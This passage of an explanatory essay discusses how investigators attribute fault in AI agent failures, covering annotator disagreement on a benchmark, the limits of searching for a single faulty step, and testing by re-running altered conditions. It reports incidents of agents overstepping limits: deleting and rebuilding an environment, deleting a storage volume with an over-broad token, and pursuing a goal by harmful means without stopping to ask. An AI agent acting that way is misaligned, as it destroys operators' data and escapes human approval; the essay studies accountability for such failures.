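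People do not always agree on the faulty step either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators read each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was almost perfect on runs that averaged 29 steps (a kappa of 0.91) but lower on coding runs that averaged 120 (0.67). For about 8 percent of the coding runs, no two annotators chose the same answer. A company with logs that long should expect its experts to disagree about some of them, and a court should be wary of a program that always reports a single faulty step with confidence.

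### Why the faulty step does not settle who is responsible

Even a program that always found the faulty step would leave most of the question of responsibility open. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest wrong step "whose correction would make execution succeed", so only steps in the run can qualify. In the Kiro outage, as the newspaper describes it, a perfect program would select the decision to delete and rebuild the environment. It could not select the overly broad role or the missing second approval, because both preceded the run. A search confined to the agent's steps will always place the fault in execution, which would benefit an operator whose settings were careless.

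A program that must choose among the steps an agent took also cannot choose an omission, such as the agents' failure to stop and ask in the Davos, matplotlib and PocketOS incidents. Jiang and colleagues partly solve this by letting their method identify a missing action. But the action must be one the agent failed to take, so a spending limit that Heyneman failed to set would not count.

These benchmarks also collect runs in which the agent failed at its task. Heyneman's agent succeeded in getting him the speaking slot. The harm came from how it got the slot, so a search for the step that made the task fail would find nothing.

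Investigators could test whether the operator's conditions contributed to a failure by changing one of them and running the task again. Most tracing methods estimate the effect of a change without running it. Deng and colleagues use a model to judge from the log whether a correct step would have rescued the task, and Jiang and colleagues evaluate proposed repairs without rerunning anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators have to run the changed version and compare the results.

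For PocketOS, an investigator could build a copy of the system with dummy data and give the same model the same task a hundred times. In a second hundred runs, the stray token would only be able to manage web domains. In a third hundred, the token would keep its full permissions, but the instructions would forbid deleting storage. Suppose the agent deleted the volume in 20 of the first hundred runs, none of the second and 8 of the third. The investigator could then roughly estimate how much each safeguard would have helped, instead of assuming it as the earlier calculations of shares had to.

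The test requires a log detailed enough to rebuild the original conditions and a developer that still offers the same version of the model. Even if the test showed that the narrower token would have prevented every deletion, it would not settle the dispute between Crane and Railway over who was at fault for the broad one.
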